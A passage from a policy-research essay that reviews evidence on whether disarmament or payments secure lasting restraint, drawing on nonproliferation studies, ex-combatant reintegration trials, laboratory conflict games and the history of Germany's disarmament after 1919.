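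The evidence on what deters an attacker is less consistent. The 2009 analysis found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking, yet Fuhrmann's own case histories include governments that held back for these reasons. The United States thought the military consequences of bombing China or North Korea would be too severe, and Indian officials worried about condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. These fears may have decided some cases without producing a consistent pattern across all of them. If so, the record of strikes omits some of the targets that were most dangerous to attack.

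### Supply controls and the gas centrifuge

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that export controls no longer make it harder for most states to enrich uranium for weapons. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with declassified British and American government studies. He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control, and that outsiders would find such a programme very hard to detect.

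Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that his team had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make them. He says only Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have been held back by their own institutions, because a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He accepts that technology controls can make that weakness worse.

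The outcome in Kemp's study is a working centrifuge, not a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build weapons, and neither did most of the other countries. His histories are therefore good evidence that supply controls do not prevent latency, but much weaker evidence about whether the controls reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. They also cover only countries that started a programme, so they leave out any government that decided against starting one because evading export controls looked too difficult. The controls might also have delayed a state that eventually succeeded by ten years, and a simple count of successes would not show that delay.

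Kemp wants governments to focus more on the motives for building weapons, such as insecurity and the desire for status. But his findings also suggest a problem with paying for restraint. In the simplified bargaining example, the payer gave up on a deal once weapons became too cheap to build, so cheap centrifuges may make inducements harder to afford just as denial becomes less useful.

### The threat of losing American support

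Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions' poor record against nuclear programmes already under way leaves out most of what they achieve. He studied which countries in a global sample started a nuclear weapons programme between 1950 and 2000, and compiled a separate list of American nonproliferation sanctions.

After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions believable, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and sanctions failed to stop them. Suppose the threat keeps sixteen of twenty interested states from starting, and sanctions then fail against the other four. A count of imposed sanctions would show no successes in four attempts, although the threat had prevented sixteen programmes.

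The timing fits Miller's account. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades. Miller (2014) finds in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that threats could also stop an existing programme if the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan is one of his examples.

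The main difficulty is that, in the same period, more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules. Comparing dependent states with independent ones helps, since a change that affected everyone equally would have reduced new programmes in both groups. But dependent states often bought their nuclear technology from the United States and its allies, so tighter export rules may have affected them more. Some of the apparent effect of threatened sanctions could therefore be the effect of restricted access to technology. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject nevertheless found the argument persuasive. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence."

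Miller's result is also relevant to inducements, because the dependent states in his study received military protection, trade and aid from the United States, and the new policy made this support conditional on not seeking nuclear weapons. Withdrawing it would have been a punishment in Baldwin's sense, but the United States could punish them this way only because it had been providing the support for years. Kemp similarly argues that so many states with centrifuges stop short of building a bomb because they value their economic and security ties more. This kind of restraint may last for decades, but it probably depends on the support continuing.

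Miller (2019) recommended that states already under sanctions get prompt and meaningful relief once they agree to a bargain, with government export credits to help trade resume. He also suggested that policymakers put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with the target, even if that sometimes means lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

### How often threats succeed

The low success rates that Pauly quotes come from different bodies of evidence:

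| Source of the estimate | Whose threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blechman and Kaplan, 1978 | United States | 18% |
| George and Simons, 1994 | United States | 29% |
| Art, 2003 | United States | 31% |
| Sechser, 2011 | States that outspent their target militarily | 36% |
| Downes, 2018 | Average across major studies | 35% |

Small samples account for some of the spread in success rates. George and Simons studied seven crises and counted two successes, so one more success would have raised their rate from 29 to 43 per cent. Researchers also differ on what to count as a success. Sechser's data include partial concessions as a possible outcome. If a hundred threats produced thirty full concessions and twenty partial ones, the success rate would be 30 or 50 per cent, depending on whether partial concessions count.

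The results also depend on how a threat is defined. In his own list of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes, Pauly counts limited military force as a threat of further force, even without an explicit warning. He leaves out Israel's 2007 raid on Syria because Israel gave Syria no opportunity to concede. Another researcher might leave out every case without an ultimatum and get a different rate from the same history.

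The rates in the table cover threats over many kinds of dispute and are not specific to arms control. They may be too pessimistic for arms control, since Pauly notes that coercion over nuclear programmes "succeeds uncommonly often." The table also has no matching rate for economic inducements offered in the same disputes.

### Tests of the bargaining models

Spaniel tests a premise of his theory, that the ability to build nuclear weapons, or nuclear proficiency, gives a state bargaining power even if it has no such weapons. Under the heading of compliance, he studies how other states behave towards a proficient state, rather than whether that state keeps its promises. His outcome is whether a state reciprocates a militarized dispute by answering another state's military threat or action with its own. He presents the results as evidence of the power of nuclear proficiency.

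If states back down more often when their opponent is nuclear-proficient, that would help explain why a state without nuclear weapons can obtain concessions. But declining to answer a military threat is very different from paying a state every year not to build a bomb. Nuclear-proficient states also tend to be richer and better armed than others, and their opponents may be responding to that, so Spaniel's regressions have to separate the effect of nuclear proficiency from that of general strength.

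Bas and Coe's test bears more directly on payment. They predicted that deals would come early and late in a programme, and the historical record supported this. The pattern is hard to explain if payers respond only to how dangerous a programme has become, because deals would then become steadily more common as programmes advanced.

The result depends on what counts as a deal. Pauly observes that their cases include some in which nobody had threatened the target or imposed sanctions, such as states signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that had already lost interest in weapons might sign early because it was giving up little. That would increase the number of early deals without showing that an early offer can change a government's mind. The timing of deals also does not show how long the restraint lasted.

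### Rewards and punishments in one dataset

Policies are hard to compare when studied one at a time, because a target may face sanctions, military threats and offers of aid in the same year. In *Nuclear bargaining*, a 2010 thesis on combining rewards and punishments, Reardon found support for his theory in three cases and concluded that it deserved a broader test. At least two later projects coded rewards and punishments together.

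*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) compares policies towards states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, including sanctions, threats of force, foreign aid, security agreements and nuclear cooperation. It measures both roll-back, which includes even small steps away from a weapon, and acceleration. This is an improvement on counting only roll-backs. If a military threat led three states in ten to retreat and four to speed up, while aid led two in ten to retreat and none to speed up, a count of retreats alone would favour the threat.

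Petrovics finds that enduring commitments to cooperate were the most effective at encouraging roll-back, and that coercive policies carried the greatest risk of accelerating a programme, although some rewards failed and some punishments did not backfire. The proposed explanation is that the target also infers the sender's intentions from its policies. An offer of nuclear cooperation provides energy, but it also suggests that the sender is not planning an attack. A threat suggests the opposite and gives the target another reason to want a deterrent. In an earlier presentation, Petrovics (2018) concluded that governments should reduce demand for nuclear weapons rather than the capability to build them.

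This is the most direct statistical evidence in favour of inducements over pressure, but it does not establish that money or trade alone would have worked, because the successful commitments include defence and nuclear cooperation. The comparison also covers denial mainly in the form of military force, which Petrovics groups with coercion, rather than export controls or negotiated dismantlement.

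Cause and effect may also run the other way. A government is more likely to offer a long-term nuclear partnership to a state that already seems willing to accept inspections. If that state then scales back its programme, a statistical study will attribute the change to the partnership, even though the state may have decided on it beforehand. Controlling for known causes of proliferation reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because no dataset records leaders' private intentions.

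The dataset behind the 2018 presentation has more than 8,000 observations, each for one country in one year. It covers 68 years, with an average of about 118 countries a year. Most of those countries never sought nuclear weapons, so the number of programmes that could have responded to a policy is far smaller than the number of observations.

With so few cases, the results depend heavily on how each one is coded. Petrovics writes that Iraq and Syria both redoubled their efforts after Israel bombed them. Fuhrmann reports that Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors. Syria makes up half of the record on peacetime strikes, so it matters whether it is coded as continuing its programme or as covering up one it had lost.

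Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, also includes both kinds of policy. She examines all states that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, and codes political, military and economic rewards alongside economic and military punishments. Her tests support a theory that the best way to end a programme is to negotiate using both rewards and punishments, while military force remains a possibility. A change of leader and the state's relationship with the United States also affect the chances that a programme ends. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review summarizes her advice as making nuclear weapons harder to acquire and easier to surrender, which combines denial with inducement.

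Petrovics is more worried than Mehta about the effect of threats. Their results could be compatible if threats help when force is a distant possibility but backfire when it seems imminent or likely whatever the target does. Pauly's work on assurances gives some reason to expect this. To test it, a researcher would need to code how believable each threat and promise was at the time, which is much harder than coding whether a government made one.

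This kind of research is weak at showing whether restraint lasts. Mehta treats the 2015 nuclear agreement as Iran's decision to renounce its nuclear ambitions, but the United States left the agreement three years later, so the signing is poor evidence of lasting restraint.

### Peace after wars

Studies of peace settlements use a larger set of cases and usually measure how long the peace lasts. Many use hazard models, which estimate the chance that fighting will resume in a given year if it has not resumed already. If that chance is 5 per cent every year, peace has a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 60 per cent if the annual chance is 2.5 per cent. These studies count a loser that secretly rebuilds its army without fighting as being at peace, so they are better evidence about avoiding war than about keeping a state disarmed.

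Suzanne Werner's 1999 article *The Precarious Nature of Peace* compares three explanations for why wars between states resume. The original issues may remain unsettled, nobody may enforce the settlement, or a change in relative power may give one side a reason to demand new terms. She finds the strongest support for the change in power. This suggests that temporary disarmament is risky, because the loser will grow stronger if the limits expire or the victor stops enforcing them, and may then want to renegotiate. A possible objection is that some changes in power are preparations for a war that a government has already decided to fight.

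Virginia Page Fortna has more confidence in the terms of the agreement. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and her book *Peace Time* (2004), she studied about fifty ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, even when she controlled for the cost of the war, the decisiveness of the victory and the balance of capabilities. Demilitarized zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped. A demilitarized zone is a narrow form of denial by consent. Both armies can keep their weapons but must stay out of the strip between them, which makes a surprise attack harder. She does not highlight general limits on arms.

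Enemies do not choose their agreements at random either. They may accept strong terms because they already want peace, which would make the terms look more effective than they are. If they instead insist on peacekeepers and buffer zones because they expect trouble, some of the benefit would be hidden. Fortna tries to control for this but cannot fully measure how much each side wanted another war.

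*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined interstate wars from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when the victor replaced the loser's government. Regime change goes further than removing weapons because it changes who decides whether to rebuild them. But a victor can usually impose a government only after a crushing defeat, when it may also disarm the country, station troops there and pay for reconstruction. The victors did all of this in West Germany and Japan after 1945, so it is difficult to credit the lasting peace there to the new governments alone.

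These three studies mainly examine military, diplomatic and political terms. None separately estimates the effect of aid, trade or reconstruction, so they cannot show whether paying a defeated state makes it less likely to fight again, or whether payment works better once the victor has disarmed it.

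## Experiments with former fighters and with conflict games

None of the studies of peace settlements could separate the effect of money from the effects of everything else a victor does. An experiment can, because the researchers decide who is paid. If they choose by lottery, the people selected for payment differ from the rest only by chance, including in how much they want to go back to fighting.

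Researchers cannot randomly choose which governments lose their weapons capability and which are rewarded for restraint. No cabinet would decide at random whose reactors to bomb or whom to open its markets to, and there are too few weapons programmes for random assignment to produce comparable groups. The experiments that come closest use former rebels, volunteers playing for small sums in a laboratory, and survey respondents who read about imaginary crises.

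These findings carry over poorly to states. A former fighter who breaks a deal can be arrested, but a government usually cannot. Many fighters also treat war as a job, so a farm income competes with what a recruiter offers. A government may want a nuclear weapon because it fears invasion, and no payment makes up for that. A state also contains generals, scientists and rival parties, who may disagree about whether to take the money. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people respond to payments and promises than about how large a payment would stop a weapons programme.

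### Former fighters in Liberia

After a civil war, governments and aid agencies often run programmes of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR). Fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units, and receive cash, training or help finding work. Like paid dismantlement, a full programme removes capability with the fighters' consent and offers them an inducement.

Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, tested the inducement alone on more than a thousand Liberian men considered at high risk of returning to violence. Most were former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who was offered agricultural training, counselling and the supplies needed to start farming.

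Some men turn down a place on such a programme, and those who accept may be the ones who already wanted to farm. Researchers therefore compare everyone who was offered a place with everyone who was not. Suppose the men offered places spend an average of four hours a week less on illegal mining than those who were not, and 80 per cent of the men offered places accept. If the offer changed nothing for those who refused, the programme reduced illegal mining by an average of five hours a week among those who accepted.

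Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted were doing more farm work, earning more from it, and spending fewer working hours on illicit activities. The war that broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire after the disputed 2010 election was an unplanned test of their restraint, because Liberians with combat experience could hope to be hired to fight. Men who had been through the programme showed less interest in mercenary work.

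Some of the men never received their capital inputs and expected a later cash transfer instead. These men reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most. Training without capital seems to have done little to raise their incomes, so better farming probably doesn't explain their restraint. They may have held back because they could lose the transfer by leaving for a war or getting arrested.

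This comparison is weaker than the main one because the lottery decided who was offered the programme, not who missed out on the capital. The men still waiting may have differed from the others in ways that affected their interest in fighting. They also had a reason to give interviewers respectable answers if they thought the answers might affect their payment.

If the explanation is right, it supports Baldwin's point that continuing payments give the payer leverage which a single payment does not. It also makes the average result weaker evidence of durable restraint. That average combines men who were still owed money with men who had received everything, and the men who were owed money changed more, so the effect on the others was smaller than the average suggests. Following the waiting men after their cash arrived would test durability better, but the fourteen-month survey came too early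 to do this.

People also have to believe the promise. Those who have waited in vain once are unlikely to respond in the same way to the next promise, so a payer probably couldn't sustain good behavior by keeping everyone waiting, even though the waiting men behaved best.

### Burundi and Sierra Leone

Most research on DDR compares fighters who joined a programme with those who did not, or describes former fighters without a comparison group. Comparing joiners with non-joiners is subject to selection effects, because the men who stay away may be those still loyal to their commanders.

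Burundi offers a better comparison. After the civil war of 1993 to 2004, the World Bank supported a reintegration programme for former combatants, but an administrative failure delayed the benefits for some of them. *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* (Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii, 2013) uses these men as a control group. The study is a quasi-experiment: the delay had little to do with anything the men had done, so it divided them roughly as a lottery would have.

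Their survey in the summer of 2007 showed that the programme reduced the share of former combatants living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points and moderately improved their livelihoods. Good Authority's *Reintegrating rebels into civilian life* (2010), a summary by the same researchers, reports that these economic gains did not lead to greater political or social reintegration. The men were somewhat more likely to say they preferred civilian life to being a combatant, but they were no more satisfied with the peace process and no more favourable towards the government.

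This is a problem for any theory that payment works by changing what people want. The men could have been better off and just as ready to fight if the peace broke down. But a man can dislike a government and still decide that fighting it is a poor way to make a living, and the survey measured attitudes more directly than willingness to take up arms. The Liberian trial is more informative about that willingness because its participants were asked about mercenary work during an actual war.

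There are other reasons to be cautious about the political result. In a guide to evaluation methods, the Environmental Peacebuilding Association notes that the two groups in Burundi differed in their circumstances as well as their benefits, and that the survey followed soon after the programme. The Association considers it an ethical advantage that the control group was also due to receive benefits eventually, but this makes the result harder to interpret. If the Liberian findings apply in Burundi, men still waiting for a payment have a particular reason to stay on good terms with whoever will pay it. Comparing paid men with waiting men could then miss a political effect that a comparison with men who expected nothing would have found.

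Economic gains of this kind may not last either. *Buying Peace*, a separate study of Burundi, tracked the effects of demobilization cash through repeated surveys of the same rural households. Ex-combatants' households spent more in the short run, and their neighbours also benefited, but both effects appear to have faded.

Humphreys and Weinstein's *Demobilization and Reintegration* (2007) surveyed about a thousand former combatants from Sierra Leone's civil war and found little evidence that internationally funded programmes had helped them to demobilize or reintegrate. Fighters' own histories mattered more than the programmes. Those who had served in units that abused civilians had the most trouble being accepted by their communities, and wealthier and better-educated fighters had more difficulty reintegrating economically and politically.

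Fighters in this survey had chosen whether to take part in the programmes, so it was not an experiment. Gilligan and colleagues argue that this kind of self-selection is why earlier studies found reintegration programmes ineffective. In Burundi, where the delay provided a better comparison group, the economic benefits were clear. Self-selection is less likely to explain the weak political effects, because the studies in both countries found them despite their different designs.

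Blattman and Annan's lottery gives the strongest evidence of the three that payment changed conduct, but it covers only one programme in one country. The *Ex-combatant reintegration* page of an evidence map by 3ie, an organization that promotes impact evaluation, lists only the Burundi and Sierra Leone studies. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025) reviewed research on reintegrating former members of armed groups, mainly experiments and quasi-experiments, and judged the causal evidence limited and highly specific to its context. In countries recovering from war, researchers have run more experiments on topics such as policing, justice and jobs than on how to keep a peace agreement from collapsing.

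### The missing test of disarmament

None of these studies isolates the effect of collecting weapons. Both groups in Burundi had already demobilized, so the comparison shows what the benefits added afterwards. The Liberian programme gave men training and capital years after their war had ended. The programmes surveyed in Sierra Leone combined disarmament with assistance, and the survey could not separate their effects.

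A researcher comparing the two policies would need four groups. One would hand in its weapons without compensation, one would receive money and keep its weapons, one would hand in its weapons and receive money, and one would do neither. The third group would show whether the policies reinforce each other. If disarmament alone prevented ten attacks a year and money alone prevented ten, but the two together prevented thirty, each policy would make the other more effective. If together they prevented only twelve, they would mostly be substitutes, and a government could save money by choosing one.

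Nobody has run this trial because fighters told to disarm without payment might refuse or hide their best weapons, and those who obeyed would be vulnerable to neighbours who had been paid and left armed. Rifles are also easy to replace in a country that has just had a civil war. Even a successful trial would be weak evidence about reactors and centrifuge plants, which take years to rebuild.

### Side-payments in the laboratory

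Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over the rules. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, gave pairs of people a prize worth 60 to fight over. Each player chose how much to spend on the fight and lost that money, win or lose. A player's chance of winning equaled his share of the total spending, so someone who spent 20 against an opponent's 10 had a two-thirds chance. Economists call this a Tullock contest. As in an arms race, both sides would save money if neither took part.

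A player who cares only about money does best to spend 15 if his opponent also spends 15. He then has an even chance of winning 60, worth 30 on average, which leaves him an expected 15 after his spending. Spending 20 would raise his chance of winning to 57 per cent but lower his expected earnings to 14.3, and spending 10 would lower them to 14. Together the two players expect to earn 30, half the value of the prize, because they waste the other half on fighting.

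The experiment had three versions. In the baseline version, the players fought. In the other two, one player (the proposer) could first offer the other (the responder) a side-payment in return for not fighting. A responder who accepted could not fight if the agreement was binding, but could take the money and fight anyway if it was non-binding.

| Version | Predicted offer | Predicted outcome | Predicted joint earnings | Behaviour in the laboratory |
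|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side-payment | None possible | Both spend 15 and fight | 30 | Players spent money fighting |
| Binding | 15 | Responder accepts, no fight | 60 | Less conflict, but about three in ten responders refused |
| Non-binding | 0 | Both spend 15 and fight | 30 | Joint earnings rose, though by less than with binding offers |

The binding version has no commitment problem, and both players know what is at stake. Under standard bargaining models, every pair should therefore have made a deal. But about three in ten responders refused, even though the offers were closer to an equal split than the theory predicted.

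Refusing was probably expensive. Kimbrough and Sheremeta note that players in earlier contest experiments spent between 50 and 200 per cent more than the theory predicts. If both players overspend by 50 per cent, each spends 22.5 and can expect only 7.5 from the fight, so a responder who turns down an offer of 20 gives up 12.5 on average. Players may overspend because they misjudge the odds or enjoy winning. The binding game also resembles the ultimatum game, in which people often reject a share they consider unfair even though they then get nothing.

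If governments share any of this resentment of lopsided deals, the prices calculated from bargaining models will be too low. In the earlier numerical example, the payer kept most of the gain from restraint, and a proud government might refuse those terms. Governments have more time and better advice than laboratory volunteers, but they also have to defend the deal to a public that may find it humiliating.

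The non-binding version is closer to arms control, where courts cannot enforce the bargain. A selfish responder should take any payment and then fight, so a selfish proposer should offer nothing. Yet the chance to offer payments made the pairs better off. Avoided fights accounted for 87 per cent of the improvement over the baseline when deals were binding, but only 39 per cent when they were non-binding. The other 61 per cent of the improvement under non-binding deals came from players spending less when they did fight.

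In arms control, an unenforceable payment may be better at slowing an arms race than at preventing one. Counting treaties kept and broken would miss that benefit, because a pair that fought but spent little on fighting would count as a failure. People also make such payments outside the laboratory. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a study in rural Paraguay in which 42 per cent of households admitted giving gifts to potential thieves to discourage them from stealing.

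The proposer could not recover the payment in this experiment, and changing that rule could also matter. Suppose a payment of s were added to the prize if the responder chose to fight, making the prize 60 + s. The responder could then expect a quarter of that from fighting, compared with s from staying out, so any payment above 20 would make peace the better choice without a court to enforce the deal. Kimbrough and Sheremeta point out that a recoverable payment makes a non-binding deal effectively binding in theory, but they left testing whether people would behave that way to later research. The nearest equivalent between governments might be money held in an account that the payer can freeze.

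The players bargained before spending anything on the fight, and Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that the results might change if players armed first and negotiated afterwards, as states with weapons programmes often do. The fight also left the prize intact, whereas a war would usually destroy some of it, which ought to make peace more attractive.

In a follow-up, *Why can't we be friends?*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014) again used non-binding payments and looked at what happens when players feel they have earned their position. As before, the theory predicted no offers and constant conflict, but the players behaved differently. This gives some support to the earlier finding, although the same two researchers ran both studies using much the same game.

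### Commitment, reward and punishment

Kimbrough and other co-authors looked more closely at broken agreements in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2015). Players could settle a dispute through a non-binding procedure, so the loser could ignore the result and fight. Many accepted the result anyway, and those who had paid to use the procedure were the most likely to do so. But fewer groups used the procedure when it cost money, and conflict was more common overall than when the procedure was free or compulsory.

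An agreement's record among its members can therefore be misleading. Suppose ten pairs of rivals can join an agreement for free, all of them join, and three later fight. Now suppose joining is costly, so only four pairs join. None of those four fights, but the other six all fight. The costly agreement has a perfect record among its members, but there are twice as many fights. A treaty with demanding terms may look successful for the same reason.

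Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, compared rewards with punishments directly. One player decided how to divide a sum of money with another. Depending on the version, the second player then had no way to respond, could pay to reward the first, could pay to punish the first, or could choose between rewarding and punishing. Research on disarmament lacks this four-group design. Rewards alone did little to make the first player more generous, punishments alone did somewhat more, and having both available increased generosity dramatically.

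Rewards alone may have done badly partly because nobody had promised them. The first player had to be generous and hope for a reward, which a selfish second player would not pay. A government that dismantles its plant before the aid arrives is in a similar position. A signed schedule of payments should work better than an unspoken hope of reward, so the result is only weak evidence against inducements in general. It is better evidence that a reward works best when the payer can also respond to bad behaviour, which agrees with Mehta's statistical finding in favour of combining the two. However, the punishment in this game took away money and left the first player just as able to be selfish next time, so the experiment tests coercion but not denial.

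Under Pauly's assurance dilemma, a payer strong enough to punish may also look likely to punish whatever the target does. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro ask whether people trust a powerful coercer's promise to leave a compliant target alone. Survey experiments suit this question because researchers can describe the same dispute to everyone and change only the strength of the state making the demand. In real crises, strong states also tend to differ from weak ones in their demands, allies and past conduct, so it is hard to tell what made a target distrust them. But respondents lose nothing if they misjudge an imaginary coercer, while a government that misjudges a real one may be overthrown. Officials who have dealt with a rival for years may also rely far more on its record than on its strength.

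## Germany disarmed twice, 1919 to 1955

Germany offers a rough substitute for an experiment, because it lost two world wars within thirty years and lived under different terms after each. In 1919 the victors limited its army, sent inspectors into its factories and demanded reparations. Twenty years later it had rearmed and invaded Poland. After 1945 the victors disarmed it completely and then helped its western half to recover, and it has not started a war since. Comparing Germany with itself holds some things constant, such as its coal, steelworks and location. But the victors changed much more than how generous they were, so the comparison does not by itself show the popular lesson that punishment failed and generosity worked.

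### The terms of 1919

Disarming Germany was not one of the Allies' original war aims. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) traces the policy to British electoral politics. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, was campaigning to abolish conscription and could bring British troops home sooner if Germany had few soldiers. French leaders had little faith in disarmament and wanted to keep an army on German soil. Britain got a German army of volunteers instead of conscripts, and in return France got the limit on that army's size cut from 400,000 men to 100,000 during the talks.

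*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) lists the other main terms of the Treaty of Versailles. Officers had to serve for 25 years and other soldiers for 12, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by rotating large numbers of young men through the army. Germany had to abolish the General Staff, which planned its wars, and give up tanks, heavy artillery, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. It could make arms only in factories the Allies approved, and it could keep no troops or forts west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of the east bank.

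Germany took no part in the negotiations and signed under threat of invasion and a continuing blockade. German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* notes that nationalists saw the limits as a way to keep the country permanently defenceless against France. The treaty's preamble presented German disarmament as the first step towards limits for every country. The other powers never followed, and German officials used this to demand new terms. Tanner blames the settlement's collapse more on that failure than on the decision to impose terms without negotiating.

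### Inspection and its limits

The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. Tanner counts 33,381 inspections in about forty months of actual work, or roughly 28 a day. Germany had to destroy its surplus weapons itself while the commission watched, whereas United Nations inspectors later ran the destruction of Iraq's weapons themselves. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

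Nobody could say what share of the total this was, because the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons before the inspectors began counting. The treaty also did not define war material, so inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles qualified.

German officials also obstructed the inspectors. The Allies had asked for a German liaison committee to coordinate the work, and according to Koch and colleagues, its first head was a Prussian general who strongly opposed the treaty. Liaison officers delayed visits, and factories almost always had warning of "surprise" inspections. Inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels at one plant in Saxony. In 1924, crowds in two Bavarian towns stoned the inspectors' vehicles. In New Zealand, the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported the commission's complaints about hidden weapons and the military training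 of young people.

The commission responded by paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they exposed, with money the German government had to advance. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people.

Threats of occupation got results at first. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany complied, and by that autumn it had met most of the military terms. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr anyway because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany then refused to cooperate with French and Belgian inspectors, and inspections stopped for almost two years. Pauly's assurance dilemma helps explain the change. Germany had given way on weapons to avoid an occupation, then suffered the same occupation over reparations, so it had less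 reason to give way again.

When inspections resumed, the commission spent five months visiting more than 2,000 sites and found that Germany was complying in 95 per cent of cases. The other 5 per cent included a surviving general staff, military training for volunteers, an oversized police force and arms factories not converted to civilian work. This percentage gives every item the same weight, although a general staff probably mattered more than a large number of missing rifles.

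The inspecting governments also disagreed. France at first held four of the commission's nine votes and could usually get a majority. In 1923 the Allies changed the rule to unanimity, which gave Britain a veto, and inspections slowed. Britain wanted a stable Germany and worried more about communism than about breaches of the treaty, while France regarded every breach as a threat.

### Secret rearmament

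The treaty removed weapons but left Germany with its officers, engineers and arms companies. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, re-established the General Staff under the name "Troops Office". Long terms of service turned the small army into a highly trained core around which Germany could later build a large one, an effect the Allies had not intended.

Marshal Foch, the French commander, had wanted the Allies to control German military spending, but the final treaty left this out, and Germany invested heavily in research. The treaty also failed to stop German companies from making arms abroad. The steel and arms firm Krupp worked on artillery and tanks in Sweden and the Netherlands. From 1925 its designers worked under a false company name on eight types of artillery and a family of tanks that they called tractors. German engineers designed submarines in the Netherlands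 and then for Japan, Spain, Finland and Turkey, and German crews helped test some of them at sea.

The most serious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors' unlimited access to Germany did not apply. The Soviet army wanted German technology, and the German army wanted somewhere to practise with forbidden weapons. After the two countries signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, they set up a tank school at Kazan and an air base at Lipetsk, where almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained. The two armies also experimented with poison gas at Saratov.

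Tanner doubts that these breaches made Germany strong. Even if Germany had called up every illegally trained man, its army would have been smaller than France's peacetime army, and it had no heavy weapons. Koch and colleagues regard the same activities as the foundation of Hitler's army. Both judgements can be true, since Germany's remaining capability stayed low for about fifteen years while its capacity to rearm grew. The treaty delayed German rearmament, and the value of that delay depended on how the Allies used it.

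The Allies gradually stopped enforcing Germany's disarmament. Under the Locarno agreements of 1925 Germany accepted its western borders, and in January 1926 Allied troops left the northern Rhineland despite the unresolved breaches. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union, and a former head of the German government described it in parliament. The Allies took no action and, according to the State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, withdrew their control commission on 31 January 1927.

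Allied leaders knew that disarmament was incomplete. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported Foch's announcement that Germany had fully complied, but added that Foch of all people knew this was untrue. In the magazine's view, the Allies had decided that Germany was weak enough for France to be safe. Hansard's *Peace Treaties (Disarmament)* records that the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, called the result "on the whole satisfactory and adequate".

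The commission's final report was less reassuring. Its findings included hidden arms, a militarised police force and training directed towards war, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*. Anthony Eden told the House of Commons in November 1933 that the report had been in the League of Nations' archives since July 1927 (Hansard, 1933). A Belgian senator had parts of it published the week Eden spoke.

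After Hitler came to power in 1933, he also rearmed in secret at first. In March 1935 he publicly rejected the military terms, brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy, including submarines, 35 per cent the size of Britain's. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland. Koch and colleagues write that French or British forces could have driven them out quickly, but both governments overestimated German strength and neither would act alone. They also find that only threats of occupation had done much to secure compliance in the 1920s, though they accept that a long occupation might have destabilised the German republic.

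### Keynes and his critics

The economist John Maynard Keynes represented the British Treasury at the peace conference and resigned in protest in June 1919. That December he published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, which argued that the economic terms would ruin the settlement.

Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) starts from the fact that much of Europe had depended on German coal and industry before the war. The treaty took part of Germany's coal and iron ore, most of its merchant ships and its property abroad, yet required it to pay very large reparations. Germany could keep up these payments only by exporting more than it imported, but it had lost much of what it needed to export, and the Allies did not want a flood of German goods. Keynes put the most Germany could pay at about £2 billion, and he expected demands far above that to produce poverty, upheaval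 and eventually revenge. He wanted modest fixed reparations, cancellation of the Allies' debts to one another, freer trade and an international loan. The book says little about the limits on the German army, but it is relevant here because Keynes argues that a country with no economic future has little reason to keep the peace.

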